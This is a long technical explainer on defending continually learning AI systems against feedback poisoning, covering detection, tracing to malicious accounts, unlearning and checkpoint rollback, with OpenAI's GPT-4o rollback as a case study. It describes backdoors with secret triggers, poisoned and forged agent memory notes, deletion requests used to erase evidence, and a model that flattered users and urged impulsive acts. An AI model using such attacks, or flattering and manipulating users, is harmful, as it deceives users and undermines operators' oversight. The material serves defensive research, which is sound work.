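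To check a deletion, Schneider and colleagues compared the system's answers without the folder to those of a system that had never used it. A case passed if the difference was within twice the normal random variation, and 82% of cases passed for one model and 89% for the other. The pass rate depends mostly on this threshold. It was at least 97% when they allowed three times the normal variation and below 25% when they allowed only the normal variation. A better reason to trust the deletion is that no user's data ever entered the shared weights.

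Deleting one adapter can badly hurt performance if the adapters were trained together, even if each is stored in a separate file. Pathak and Krishna also gave each person a separate adapter, but trained each one while the others were active. When they deleted one person's adapter, a simulated robot arm's success rate fell from 76% to 2%, because the adapters had learned to work together. Schneider and colleagues avoid this problem by training each personal adapter with only the frozen shared parts.

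The drawback, as with any personal weights, is that users no longer benefit from one another's feedback. If a programming library renames a command, each user has to teach the assistant the new name separately.

As a compromise, an operator could train one adapter for each company or team. If the operator divided the assistant's ordinary users into 100 equal groups, each adapter would learn from 98 ordinary ratings a day during the attack instead of 9,800. A small group is also easier to take over. If all 200 malicious accounts joined one group, they would supply 67% of its ratings, but the damage would stay within that group and the operator could delete its adapter. This approach works best where membership is hard to fake, as in a company that controls its own accounts.

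### Sparse memory inside the model

Sparse memory layers try to keep separate lessons apart while still sharing them among all users. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a language model with a pool of a million memory slots. Each word fragment draws on only a small number of them. During an update, the system changes only the slots that matter most to the new material, which it finds by giving each slot i this score:

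score(i) = [ c(i) / Σⱼ c(j) ] · log[ (N + 1) / (n(i) + 1) ]

Here c(i) is how often the new batch uses the slot, N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and n(i) is how many of those batches use the slot. A high score means the new batch uses the slot heavily but general text rarely does.

After the model learned 1,000 facts through sparse updates, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% when training changed all the weights. This is good evidence that sparse updates reduce catastrophic forgetting, but Lin and colleagues didn't test deletion.

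Sparse updates could make deletion easier, because the operator could save the old contents of the slots that each update changes. With 500 slots of 1,024 numbers each, the saved copy would take about 1 MB per training step. Restoring it would reverse the latest step exactly. Reversing an older step this way would be less reliable, because later updates might have changed the same slots, and restoring the old contents would erase those later changes too. Lin and colleagues found that a single fact typically involves 100 to 500 slots, so overlaps seem likely. The operator would also need to keep different accounts in separate batches, because otherwise a malicious rating and an honest one could change the same slots in the same step.

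In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion parameters, so developers may not need to train a model from scratch. They also tried another rule for choosing memory slots, which helped on one set of questions but slightly increased forgetting on another.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, make memories expire instead. They store each fact about a user in two of the 32 columns of an adapter, which gives 496 possible pairs. Each column fades at its own rate, so a fact about today's lunch can disappear while a fact about someone's job remains. In simulated user histories, the system scored 56% on tests of recalling current facts and responding that it didn't know expired ones, compared with 50% for a store of text notes. The best standard continual learning method scored 42%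 and never identified a fact as expired.

Two randomly chosen pairs share a column about 12% of the time. When they do, the newer fact replaces the older fact's rate of fading. An operator could give feedback from unknown accounts a short lifetime as a trial period, but useful corrections would then fade as quickly as poisoned ones unless other users repeated them.

### Text notes with a recorded origin

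Notes outside the model are much easier to separate, since each one can carry a label showing where it came from. In June 2026, Wu, Ding and colleagues, in *Forget to Improve*, tested such labels on agents whose weights never change. The agents keep notes on past tasks and share them with other agents. Their system, Curator, scores each note m:

ρ(m) = [ V(m) − λ · H(m) ] / b(m)

V is the note's estimated value for future tasks, H is the estimated harm it could do, b is its size, and λ is the weight given to harm relative to value. H depends partly on where the note came from. A note from outside counts as riskier than one the agent wrote itself, especially if it reads like an instruction and later experience hasn't supported it. Curator discards low-scoring notes and refuses to accept them from other agents.

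With four poisoned notes in the memory, attacks succeeded 75% of the time when the agent kept everything, and never when it used Curator. Removing only the origin check brought the rate back to 75%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks barely changed (60.4% against 60.5%). A score based on usefulness alone doesn't stop these attacks because the attacker writes notes that look useful. The check also cut the attack success rate between physical devices from about 64% to 3%.

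Wu and colleagues also let the attacker forge the label, so that a poisoned note appeared to be the agent's own. Attacks then succeeded up to 30% of the time with 15 poisoned notes. This is still well below the unprotected rate, probably because the check also uses a note's wording and history. Even so, the system should assign the label itself when a note arrives, and attackers should be unable to edit it. Even an accurate label is of limited use against the 200 accounts in the invented example, because they belong to registered users. The operator could use the label to delete all their notes after identifying the accounts, but not to tell that the accounts were malicious.

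### When users ask for deletion

The records that help an operator repair a model also contain people's questions, their feedback on the answers and the times of both, so privacy law may require the operator to delete them. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances.

*Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) formulated the problem of an agent that keeps learning but must forget particular tasks when its user asks. It offered a first method for forgetting such a task exactly while trying to preserve everything else. An operator defending against attacks has the added difficulty of wanting to keep evidence about people whose data it may have to forget.

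As Pathak and Krishna note, every checkpoint saved after a user's first session is influenced by that user, so a full deletion has to cover the old checkpoints and the log as well as the current model. Suppose an honest user first rates an answer on day 5 and asks for deletion at the end of day 80. The operator would have to repeat 76 updates to remove one person's ratings, then delete the original checkpoints from those days. The operator would probably collect requests and handle them together, since removing 20 users scattered through the run takes little more retraining than removing one early user.

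The log can hold less personal information than it seems to need. Abdullah X's system deletes the text of removed examples before the repair and keeps only their identifiers to mark where the examples were. The identifiers may still reveal who someone is, so *Unlearning at Scale* suggests replacing them with codes that depend on a secret key. The operator could then see that 30 ratings came from the same account without storing the account's name beside them. But anyone with the key could still link the ratings to the name, and copies of the deleted text might survive in backups.

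A time limit on the records would protect users better, but the records could expire before the operator notices an attack. If the operator deleted the link between ratings and accounts after 30 days, the links for days 31 to 60 would be gone by the time it discovered the bad behaviour. The operator could still remove the attack by discarding every rating from those days, but it would also lose 294,000 ordinary ratings.

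Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues warn that a hostile user could use deletion requests to make a model worse, so the operator should check that requests are legitimate. Requests could also destroy evidence. On day 61, the attackers could ask the operator to delete the data from all 200 accounts. If the operator reran training without those accounts' ratings, it would undo the attack without knowing about it. If it deleted only the stored ratings and account details, the planted behaviour would remain in the weights, and the operator would have lost the records it needed to trace that behaviour.

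## Detecting an attack and tracing it to its source

The assistant's logs help only if the operator notices that something is wrong. The operator can first catch a problem each night, when testing the new checkpoint before releasing it, as Cursor does with Composer. In the invented example, the operator released 60 affected checkpoints before noticing the problem.

### What a release test misses

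OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests new ChatGPT models. Fixed sets of questions measure skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and safety tests mainly cover direct harm by malicious users. Experts on the staff talk to the model, and then a small group of users tries it in an A/B test. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 did well on most of these tests, yet it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. None of the tests measured flattery, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The problem was clear two days after the release was complete, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day.

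Nobody had attacked that update. It added a new reward based on users' thumbs up and down, among other changes, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. A staged release, which gives a new version to a few users first, is good at catching faults that annoy people but much worse at catching faults they enjoy. It also won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows.

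General benchmarks miss targeted poison because they average over many subjects. If an attack changes the answer to one question in 10,000, a benchmark of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of containing no affected question. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) trained models on harmless-looking text that carried a hidden bias. Scores on three reasoning and coding benchmarks typically changed by at most 0.1 points, while the share of open-ended answers with a bias about social class rose by 61.6 percentage points. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues taught models a secret response to a secret prompt by poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens. Benchmark performance did not fall, and neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training text.

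Comparing a new checkpoint with its predecessor can reveal changes that a test with a fixed pass mark would miss. *Alteron* (2026) tests successive versions of text classifiers on altered inputs and can block a release if the new version handles them worse. In a small pilot, it flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. For language models, another model can read both versions' answers and describe the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found this about as accurate as a method that examines internal signals, but reading the answers missed a planted assumption about gender that rarely showed in them. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two versions give to every possible next token. These scores can shift before the answers visibly change, even on text unrelated to the new behaviour.

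One night's change may be too small to detect, so the operator should also compare each checkpoint with one from a month earlier, although a month of drift will add many differences unrelated to any attack.

### Probing for likely targets

A probe is a test question about something an attacker might want to change, such as a company's finances or code that handles passwords. Hilel and colleagues had a judging model score each answer from 0 to 1 and counted answers scoring 0.4 or more as poisoned. The model checked for the false claims and for subtler signs, such as unfounded suspicion of the subject. It received a list of the planted claims, which a real operator wouldn't have. Insecure code is easier to probe for, because a program can scan for known weaknesses without any information about the attacker.

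Probes need many answers to detect a small change. Suppose an attack raises the share of insecure solutions from 5% to 8%. With 200 answers from each version of the model, the expected difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. With 2,000 answers from each, it is almost four times the standard error.

### Dating the change by halving

Once the operator can reproduce the bad behaviour, it can search the saved checkpoints to find when that behaviour first appeared. Programmers do something similar with Git, which records successive versions of software. They mark one version as good and a later one as bad, and Git's bisect command picks a version in the middle for them to test. Each result eliminates about half the remaining candidates.

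The assistant has 91 checkpoints, including the starting model. Suppose the bad behaviour first becomes visible on day 47. The operator knows that the starting model is good and day 90 is bad, so it tests day 45, which is good. It then tests days 67, 56, 50 and 47, which are all bad, and day 46, which is good, so day 47 is the first bad checkpoint. This search takes six tests, and this method never needs more than seven for these checkpoints, because seven halvings can separate up to 128 possible dates.

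A model may show the behaviour only some of the time, so each test needs a batch of prompts. If a good checkpoint gives the bad answer to 5% of prompts and a bad one to 30%, 100 prompts per checkpoint would almost always tell them apart. *Git Bayesect* (2026) describes a tool that can need fewer prompts. It keeps a probability for each possible date, updates them all after each result, and chooses the next test that is expected to reduce uncertainty most. In its example, the fault appears 20% of the time before a change and 80% afterwards, and any of four versions could have introduced it. One failure in the second-oldest version raises the probability that one of the two oldest versions introduced the fault from 50% to 80%. In *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (2023), Henderson, Dorward and colleagues tested a similar method on more than 13,000 test breakages at Google and found it more accurate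 than ordinary halving.

*Git Bayesect* assumes a single change, with one constant failure rate before it and another after it. Feedback poisoning may build up gradually, fade and return. Ordinary bisection will still find a good checkpoint followed by a bad one, but there may be several such pairs.

The date also marks when the behaviour first became visible, which can be long after the first poisoned rating. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, a planted behaviour stayed invisible for many training steps. If the behaviour appears on day 47, the attacker has already submitted 3,200 poisoned ratings by the end of day 46, and an operator who examined only day 47's feedback would find 200 of the 6,000. The operator could look for earlier signs by measuring the probability each checkpoint gives the bad answer, even when it produces a different one. Running this test on all 91 checkpoints would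 take little compute compared with training, and might show the probability starting to rise soon after day 31.

### From a bad answer to the ratings behind it

Simple counting can sometimes find the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI first clearly noticed this in November 2025, when use of the word had risen by 175% after a model's launch, though the habit may have started earlier. A later check found that 66.7% of the mentions came from the 2.5% of responses that used an optional "Nerdy" personality. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in those responses as in the rest. OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the data sets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs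 that mentioned the creatures.

The habit had also spread to responses without that personality, and OpenAI found many creature words in examples used to fine-tune a later model. An operator tracing poisoned feedback could have the same problem if it trains on the assistant's own answers, because some of the data that maintains the behaviour would not come from a malicious account.

The operator could make the same kind of comparison with ratings by collecting past answers that show the bad behaviour, finding similar answers that don't, and checking which accounts consistently preferred the bad ones. This works when a program can recognise the behaviour, such as leaving out a security check. It is less useful when the answers that received poisoned ratings don't resemble the behaviour those ratings cause.

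Influence functions don't need that resemblance. An influence function estimates how much more likely a particular output would have become if one training example had counted slightly more:

influence(example, output) = ∇L(output)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(example)

L is the loss, which is lower for text to which the model gives a higher probability, and ∇L is its gradient. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, so its inverse H⁻¹ gives more weight to flatter directions, in which the model's parameters move more easily. With the sign used here, a high score means that the example made the output more likely. Without H, the score is the dot product of the two gradients, which measures how well they match. If a bad answer has the gradient (2, 1), an example with the gradient (3, 1) scores 2·3 + 1·1 = 7, while one with (−1, 2) scores 0.

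*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the calculation to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from 300 million. But the scores can be unreliable when harmful examples are rare. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and tried to trace harmful answers back to them. When half the examples were harmful, three approximate methods correctly identified the most influential example for Llama2-7B at least 92.5% of the time. When only 8% were harmful, the best of the three was correct 7.3% of the time. The poisoned share in the invented example is even lower, at 0.67%.

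Li and colleagues give several reasons for the failure. Nobody can calculate H⁻¹ exactly for a model this large, and fine-tuning often stops before it reaches the minimum that the theory assumes. More fundamentally, a change in the weights doesn't always produce a corresponding change in behaviour. Comparing the model's internal signals for each example and output worked much better, with 97.7% accuracy at the 8% share. But this method is worse at finding all the harmful examples than at finding one. It put only about half of them at the top of its ranking for Llama2-7B, and 16% for Mistral-7B.

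### Fast searches and rare poison

Newer methods can search a log as large as the assistant's. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) left out H, used only the last four blocks of the network and compressed each gradient. They processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight GPUs.

They tested the method on models that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They scored each of these examples, and each of 6,000 closely matched secure ones, by how similar its gradient was to those of the harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. Finding any connection is striking because the code and the answers have so little in common on the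 surface.

The method would still flag very many ordinary ratings. Suppose the scores of poisoned and ordinary ratings follow bell curves of equal width, as far apart as the Mistral result implies. A threshold that catches half the poisoned ratings would also flag about 6% of the ordinary ones. In the invented example, this means flagging about 53,000 ordinary ratings to catch 3,000 poisoned ones. With the Qwen result, about 317,000 ordinary ratings would be flagged.

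Other recent work deals with particular weaknesses in tracing methods. *f-INE* (2025) allows for random differences between training runs, which can make an example look influential by chance. *STRIDE* (2026) estimates influence from changes in the model's internal signals and needs about a tenth as much computation as earlier methods. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) studied a backdoor whose trigger also appeared in harmless examples with correct answers, which good tracing should not flag. It found that the best mathematical description of the bad behaviour depended on both the type of corruption and the tracing method. An operator investigating an unknown attack can't be sure of the type of corruption.

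*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) is closer to the assistant's problem. It traced faults in reward models, which learn to predict people's judgements, and detected biased labelling in preference data. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, instead trained a model to name the data source behind its behaviour. Before an attack, an operator would have to set this up and decide which groups of feedback count as separate sources.

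### Searching for groups of poisoned examples

A single poisoned example usually has little effect, which is partly why it is so hard to trace. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) therefore searched for groups of poisoned examples. Their method clusters the training data by its effect on the model's weights. It then uses a quick form of unlearning to identify clusters that the attack doesn't depend on, discards them, and repeats this on the rest. Across six types of attack on image and malware classifiers, 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. An ordinary influence function scored below 69% on both measures for a simple image attack.

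*Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with one image that the attack has caused a classifier to mislabel. The method blurs the image, rotates it or shifts its colours, and pairs it with a random label. This breaks the image's connection with the poisoned training images, so their influence scores fall sharply, which the researchers call influence collapse. The scores of clean training images usually change much less. The method tries several different changes and flags a training image if its score falls far enough after nearly all of them.

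The table gives results for three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images. BadNet adds a visible patch to images, the frequency trigger spreads a faint pattern across them, and Witches' Brew makes subtle changes without altering labels.

| Attack | Images | Share of poison found | Share of flagged images that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 17.6% |
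| BadNet | CIFAR-100 | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| Frequency trigger | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 13.3% |
| Frequency trigger | CIFAR-100 | 100% | 2.9% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-100 | 62.4% | 2.1% |

Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases, even where some poisoned images had not been flagged. The next best methods did so in three. Most of the flagged images were clean, though. To find 125 images with the frequency trigger in CIFAR-100, the method flagged about 4,300 of the 50,000 training images. Accuracy hardly suffered, but losing the only ratings from a small group of users probably matters more than losing thousands of similar pictures.

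The results of tracing also depend on where it starts. On CIFAR-10, the Witches' Brew attack remained fully effective when tracing started from a known poisoned training image instead of a bad output. In a test of BadNet on larger images, starting from five bad outputs instead of one raised the share of flagged images that were poisoned from 49.0% to 66.7%. The assistant's operator should therefore collect several bad answers before tracing. *Delta-Influence* covers only image classifiers, so using it on the assistant would require an equivalent of the changed image and label, perhaps a reworded request paired with a good answer.

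### Tracing accounts instead of ratings

Each malicious account in the example gave 30 ratings, and averaging their scores would make a weak signal much clearer. If the errors in the scores were independent, averaging 30 ratings per account would raise the 60.4% Qwen result to about 93%. The improvement would be smaller for real accounts, because an honest user's ratings all reflect the same tastes, so their errors are not independent.

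Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, developed a way to separate attackers from honest participants who resemble them. They give each participant i a score:

s_i = − Σ_t α_t · ∇L(x, y; w_t)ᵀ · g_{i,t}

Here x is an input that the final model gets wrong, y is its wrong answer, w_t is the model saved in round t, g_{i,t} is the weight change participant i proposed in that round, and α_t is the step size. The score is high if the participant's proposals repeatedly made the wrong answer more likely. The assistant's operator could calculate g_{i,t} from each account's ratings and the saved checkpoints.

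Some honest participants also score highly because they have many genuine examples with the label y. To tell them apart from attackers, Jia and colleagues calculate a second score with a random input in place of x. These honest participants score highly on both, but attackers score highly only on the first. The method then groups participants with similar pairs of scores, and it traced attackers accurately in tests on five data sets. The assistant's operator could make the same comparison between insecure and safe short programs. A user who likes all short code would push the model towards both, whereas an attacker would push it only towards the insecure ones.

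Account records provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers. One group of accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also linked accounts through network addresses and other request data. A prompt that looked harmless on its own became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

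Those accounts made more than 16 million exchanges, an average of over 600 each, so they left far more evidence than 30 ratings would. Some operators still made detection harder by using several types of account or mixing their traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Removing everyone on the same network would therefore remove those customers too. Students in one class may also look like coordinated attackers because they register in the same week, share a network and rate answers to the same exercise at the same time.

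Suppose 20,000 honest accounts have each given the assistant about 45 ratings. The operator combines all its evidence and identifies 180 of the 200 malicious accounts, but also flags 1% of the honest ones. The resulting list of 380 accounts covers 5,400 poisoned ratings and about 9,000 ordinary ones. It misses another 600 poisoned ratings. Staff can examine 380 accounts by hand, but could not examine 900,000 ratings. They will probably clear some of the honest users, but they may also clear attackers with convincing histories.

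Shan and colleagues warn that mistakes in tracing can lead to false accusations. The operator can reasonably require less evidence to remove an account's past ratings from training than to close the account or accuse its owner, because removing a wrongly suspected user's ratings would only reduce that user's influence over the model.

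## How rolling back differs from forgetting chosen feedback

An operator that has traced an attack can roll the model back or try to forget only the poisoned feedback. Both remove the poison, but they lead to different weights. Let w_t be the weights after update t, B_t the ordinary feedback in that update, P_t the poisoned feedback, and U the training procedure:

w_t = U(w_{t−1}, B_t + P_t)

If the first poisoned feedback arrives in update s, a rollback returns the model to w_{s−1}. Selective forgetting aims at a different set of weights, v_t, which starts from the same checkpoint and then learns from all the later ordinary feedback:

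v_{s−1} = w_{s−1}, and v_i = U(v_{i−1}, B_i) for every update i from s to t

A rollback therefore throws away everything the model learned from B_s to B_t.

*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) compares selective forgetting to an older problem in computer science. A retroactive data structure lets a program delete an operation from the middle of a history and then answers as if the operation had never happened. Under the paper's definition, if the same data survive in two histories from some moment on, the answers from that moment on must follow the same probability distribution. Suppose an attacker poisons one of two identical assistants, and both receive the same ordinary feedback. After perfect selective forgetting, no test of their later answers could show which one was poisoned. A rollback would also erase what the poisoned assistant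 had learned from ordinary feedback since the attack began, so asking both assistants about that material would show which one had been rolled back.

The definition of v_t keeps the ordinary feedback exactly as users gave it, including reactions to the attack, such as honest votes against insecure code that the assistant would not otherwise have written. Selective forgetting therefore gives the model that would have resulted if the operator had never used the poisoned ratings. This model is slightly different from the one that would have resulted if nobody had sent them.

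Some researchers use "rollback" more broadly. In *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), "checkpoint rollback" means restoring the last checkpoint from before the attack and then repeating the later training with clean data, which is a rerun and leads to v_t.

### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each update moves the weight halfway to a new value. The model receives the values 4, 20, 4 and 4, and the 20 comes from an attacker. Without the attacker, the second update would have no data, so the weight wouldn't change at that step.

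| Update | New value | Weight with the poison | Weight without the poison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 (poison) | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.75 | 3.5 | 2.25 |

A rollback gives 2 and selective forgetting gives 3.5.

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) proposes recording which examples each batch contained and how the batch changed the weights, then subtracting the changes made by every batch that contained unwanted data. In the example, the poison moved the weight from 2 to 11. Subtracting that step of 9 from 5.75 gives −3.25, but no sequence of honest 4s could have produced a negative weight.

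The shortcut fails because the later updates depended on the poison. Updates 3 and 4 moved the weight by −3.5 and −1.75, mainly to correct the attacker's error. Without the poison, they would have moved it by +1 and +0.5. Subtracting the full 9 removes the error but leaves those corrections in place. After update 4, only 2.25 of the poison's effect remained, so that was the right amount to subtract.

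Graves and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that the discrepancy is small when few batches contain unwanted data and that a little extra training can restore performance when more do. Their method is a poor fit for the invented assistant because all 30 updates from day 31 to day 60 contain poison. Each of those updates also used 9,800 ordinary ratings, so subtracting all 30 would remove the effect of 294,000 ordinary ratings.

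### Does the poison fade by itself?

In the one-weight model, every honest update halves what is left of the poison, so an operator could just wait. Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal (2025), in *Online Learning and Unlearning*, prove a general version of this. Suppose an unwanted item moved the weights by at most Δ, and each later update shrinks the distance between any two sets of weights to at most γ times its previous size. After ℓ further updates, the remaining effect is at most:

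γ^ℓ · Δ

With γ = ½, Δ = 9 and ℓ = 2, the bound is 2.25, as in the table. The paper's simplest method waits for a deletion request, then adds random noise scaled to this bound to hide any influence the deleted data still has.

How fast the effect fades depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, Hu and colleagues show that γ can be (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the upper bound on the curvature divided by the lower bound. γ is ½ when κ = 3, but about 0.998 when κ = 1,000, so 30 updates are then guaranteed to remove only about 6% of the effect. If the loss is flat in some direction, γ is 1 and the proof does not guarantee that the effect fades.

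A large language model's loss isn't bowl-shaped, so even the weaker guarantee doesn't apply. Lai and colleagues saw a planted behaviour grow during later training on clean data. In the invented example, the bad behaviour is still visible on day 90, after 30 days of only ordinary feedback, so waiting has evidently not worked.

A rolled-back weight gets further from the target as honest updates accumulate. After update 4 in the table, the rolled-back weight is 1.5 below the target and the untouched weight is 2.25 above it. One more honest update with a value of 4 moves the target to 3.75 and the untouched weight to 4.875. The rolled-back weight is still 2, so it is now 1.75 from the target, while the untouched weight is only 1.125 from it. But distance from the target is a poor measure of harm, because most operators would prefer an assistant that is somewhat out of date to one that writes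 insecure code.

### The same feedback in a different order

If the attacker's 20 had arrived last, the weights would have been 2, 3, 3.5 and 11.75. The target would still be 3.5, but the operator would have to subtract 8.25 instead of 2.25. A rollback would reach the target exactly, because no honest update followed the poison. An operator who knew only the final weight and the poisoned value couldn't work out how much to subtract.

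Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They consider two linear models trained on the same data sets in opposite orders. Gradient ascent, which raises a model's error on the forget set, makes the two models' predictions diverge exponentially, so after enough steps at least one must miss the target. The theorem applies to methods that use only the forget set and does not cover those that also use the retain set or a record of the training.

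They also fine-tuned language models with one to 14 billion parameters on four data sets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to each. The loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20% between orders. Unlearning tended to be slowest when the model had learned the forget set last. A rollback also discards the fewest useful updates in that case, so an operator has two reasons to prefer the old checkpoint when the poison is very recent.

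### What a rollback costs the invented assistant

Rolling back from day 90 to day 30 discards 99 ordinary ratings for each poisoned one. The operator would lose fewer ordinary ratings by noticing the attack sooner.

| Noticed at the end of | Ordinary ratings discarded | Poisoned ratings discarded | Ordinary ratings per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 31 | 9,800 | 200 | 49 |
| Day 45 | 147,000 | 3,000 | 49 |
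| Day 60 | 294,000 | 6,000 | 49 |
| Day 75 | 444,000 | 6,000 | 74 |
| Day 90 | 594,000 | 6,000 | 99 |

The defences by Pawlak and colleagues and by Hu and Duan check for poison right after each update, so their rollbacks lose only one or two batches. Rolling back on day 90 discards two months of learning.

In return, a rollback requires only a date from before the attack, while selective forgetting requires a list of what to forget. Forgetting everything from the 380 suspect accounts in the tracing example would keep nearly all the ordinary feedback but leave 600 poisoned ratings in the training data. A rollback to day 30 would leave none, even if the operator hadn't identified any attackers.

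### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

In the best-documented rollback of a deployed model, OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. No attacker was involved. Several changes may have contributed to the flattery, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that employees called this version HH. Users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it prolonged conversations and praised users too much.

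The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing any weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

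The rollback removed the update's improvements along with its flattery. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI had promised better choices about when to save memories and stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics. The restored version, which employees called GG, dated from late March. It was also too flattering, and chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. The operator in the invented example would be similarly tempted to restore day 45 instead of day 30, which would keep 147,000 more ordinary ratings but also 3,000 poisoned ones.

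The rollback also left the cause in place. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and announced changes to its training. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that a full one would require more substantial changes in how developers build and train models. GPT-5, a less flattering default model, followed in August, more than three months after the rollback.

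OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each built from changes it had often tested separately, so it could withdraw one update and later reuse the parts that worked. An operator whose assistant learns every day from mixed feedback would have a harder decision, because there would be no list of separate changes to choose from.

In June 2025 OpenAI also withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The new version was meant to improve the length of answers, but automatic monitoring detected a rise in content flags. Because the change was recent and its benefit modest, OpenAI had little reason to try anything more selective than a full rollback.

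### When to roll back

A rollback makes most sense when the harm is serious and continuing, the attack began recently, and the model has learned little of value since. If the attack raised the share of insecure programs from 5% to 8%, and the assistant wrote 10,000 programs a day, each day of delay would add about 300 insecure programs. Yan, in *A Practical Guide to Maintaining Machine Learning in Production*, applies a similar rule to releases, preferring a stale model to a misbehaving one. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* describes government advice that developers should be able to restore their AI systems to "a known good state" after a compromise.

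An operator that has deleted its older checkpoints may have no such state to restore. More often, the operator is unsure when the poisoning began. In the bisection example, restoring day 46, the last checkpoint that looked good, would keep 3,200 poisoned ratings. Even restoring day 31 by mistake would keep 200, which could be enough to do harm. Going back too far is usually the less harmful mistake. Restoring a checkpoint from a week before day 30 would discard another 70,000 ordinary ratings, adding about 12% to a loss of 594,000.

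The poison can also return after a successful rollback. The restored weights are clean, but the poisoned ratings may still be in the log, the store of rehearsal examples, or the training data of a separate reward model. If the one-weight model is reset to 2 and then trains on the saved values 20, 4 and 4, it ends at 5.75 again. Before training resumes, the operator has to quarantine all stored feedback from the suspect period, and block or closely watch the accounts that might send more.

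Rolling back also removes any safety fixes made after the checkpoint. If the operator trained the assistant on day 70 to resist a new way of getting around its refusals, the day 30 checkpoint lacks that training, and by day 90 the method may be widely known. Before releasing an old checkpoint, the operator should run its current safety tests on it, including tests written after the checkpoint was made. Keeping the training examples for each safety fix in a separate, trusted set would let the operator reapply the fixes quickly.

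### A rollback as first aid

A rollback removes the effect of the 594,000 ordinary ratings from the model in service, but this loss need not be permanent because the ratings can stay in the log. The operator can run the day 30 checkpoint while preparing a better repair, then switch to the repaired model after testing it. If that takes five days, users have an outdated assistant during that time and then get back most of the improvements made after day 30.

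For this to work, the operator has to save the day 90 weights and the full log before changing anything, because it needs both to trace the attack and repair the model. It should also pause the daily updates. Otherwise, new ratings would train the old checkpoint, and the operator would have to transfer what that checkpoint learned to the repaired model.

The operator may not need to roll back every request, even temporarily. If the bad behaviour affects only one kind of request, such as requests for code that handles passwords, the operator could send those to the day 30 checkpoint and keep using the current model for everything else. That wouldn't be safe against a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because the trigger could appear in any request.

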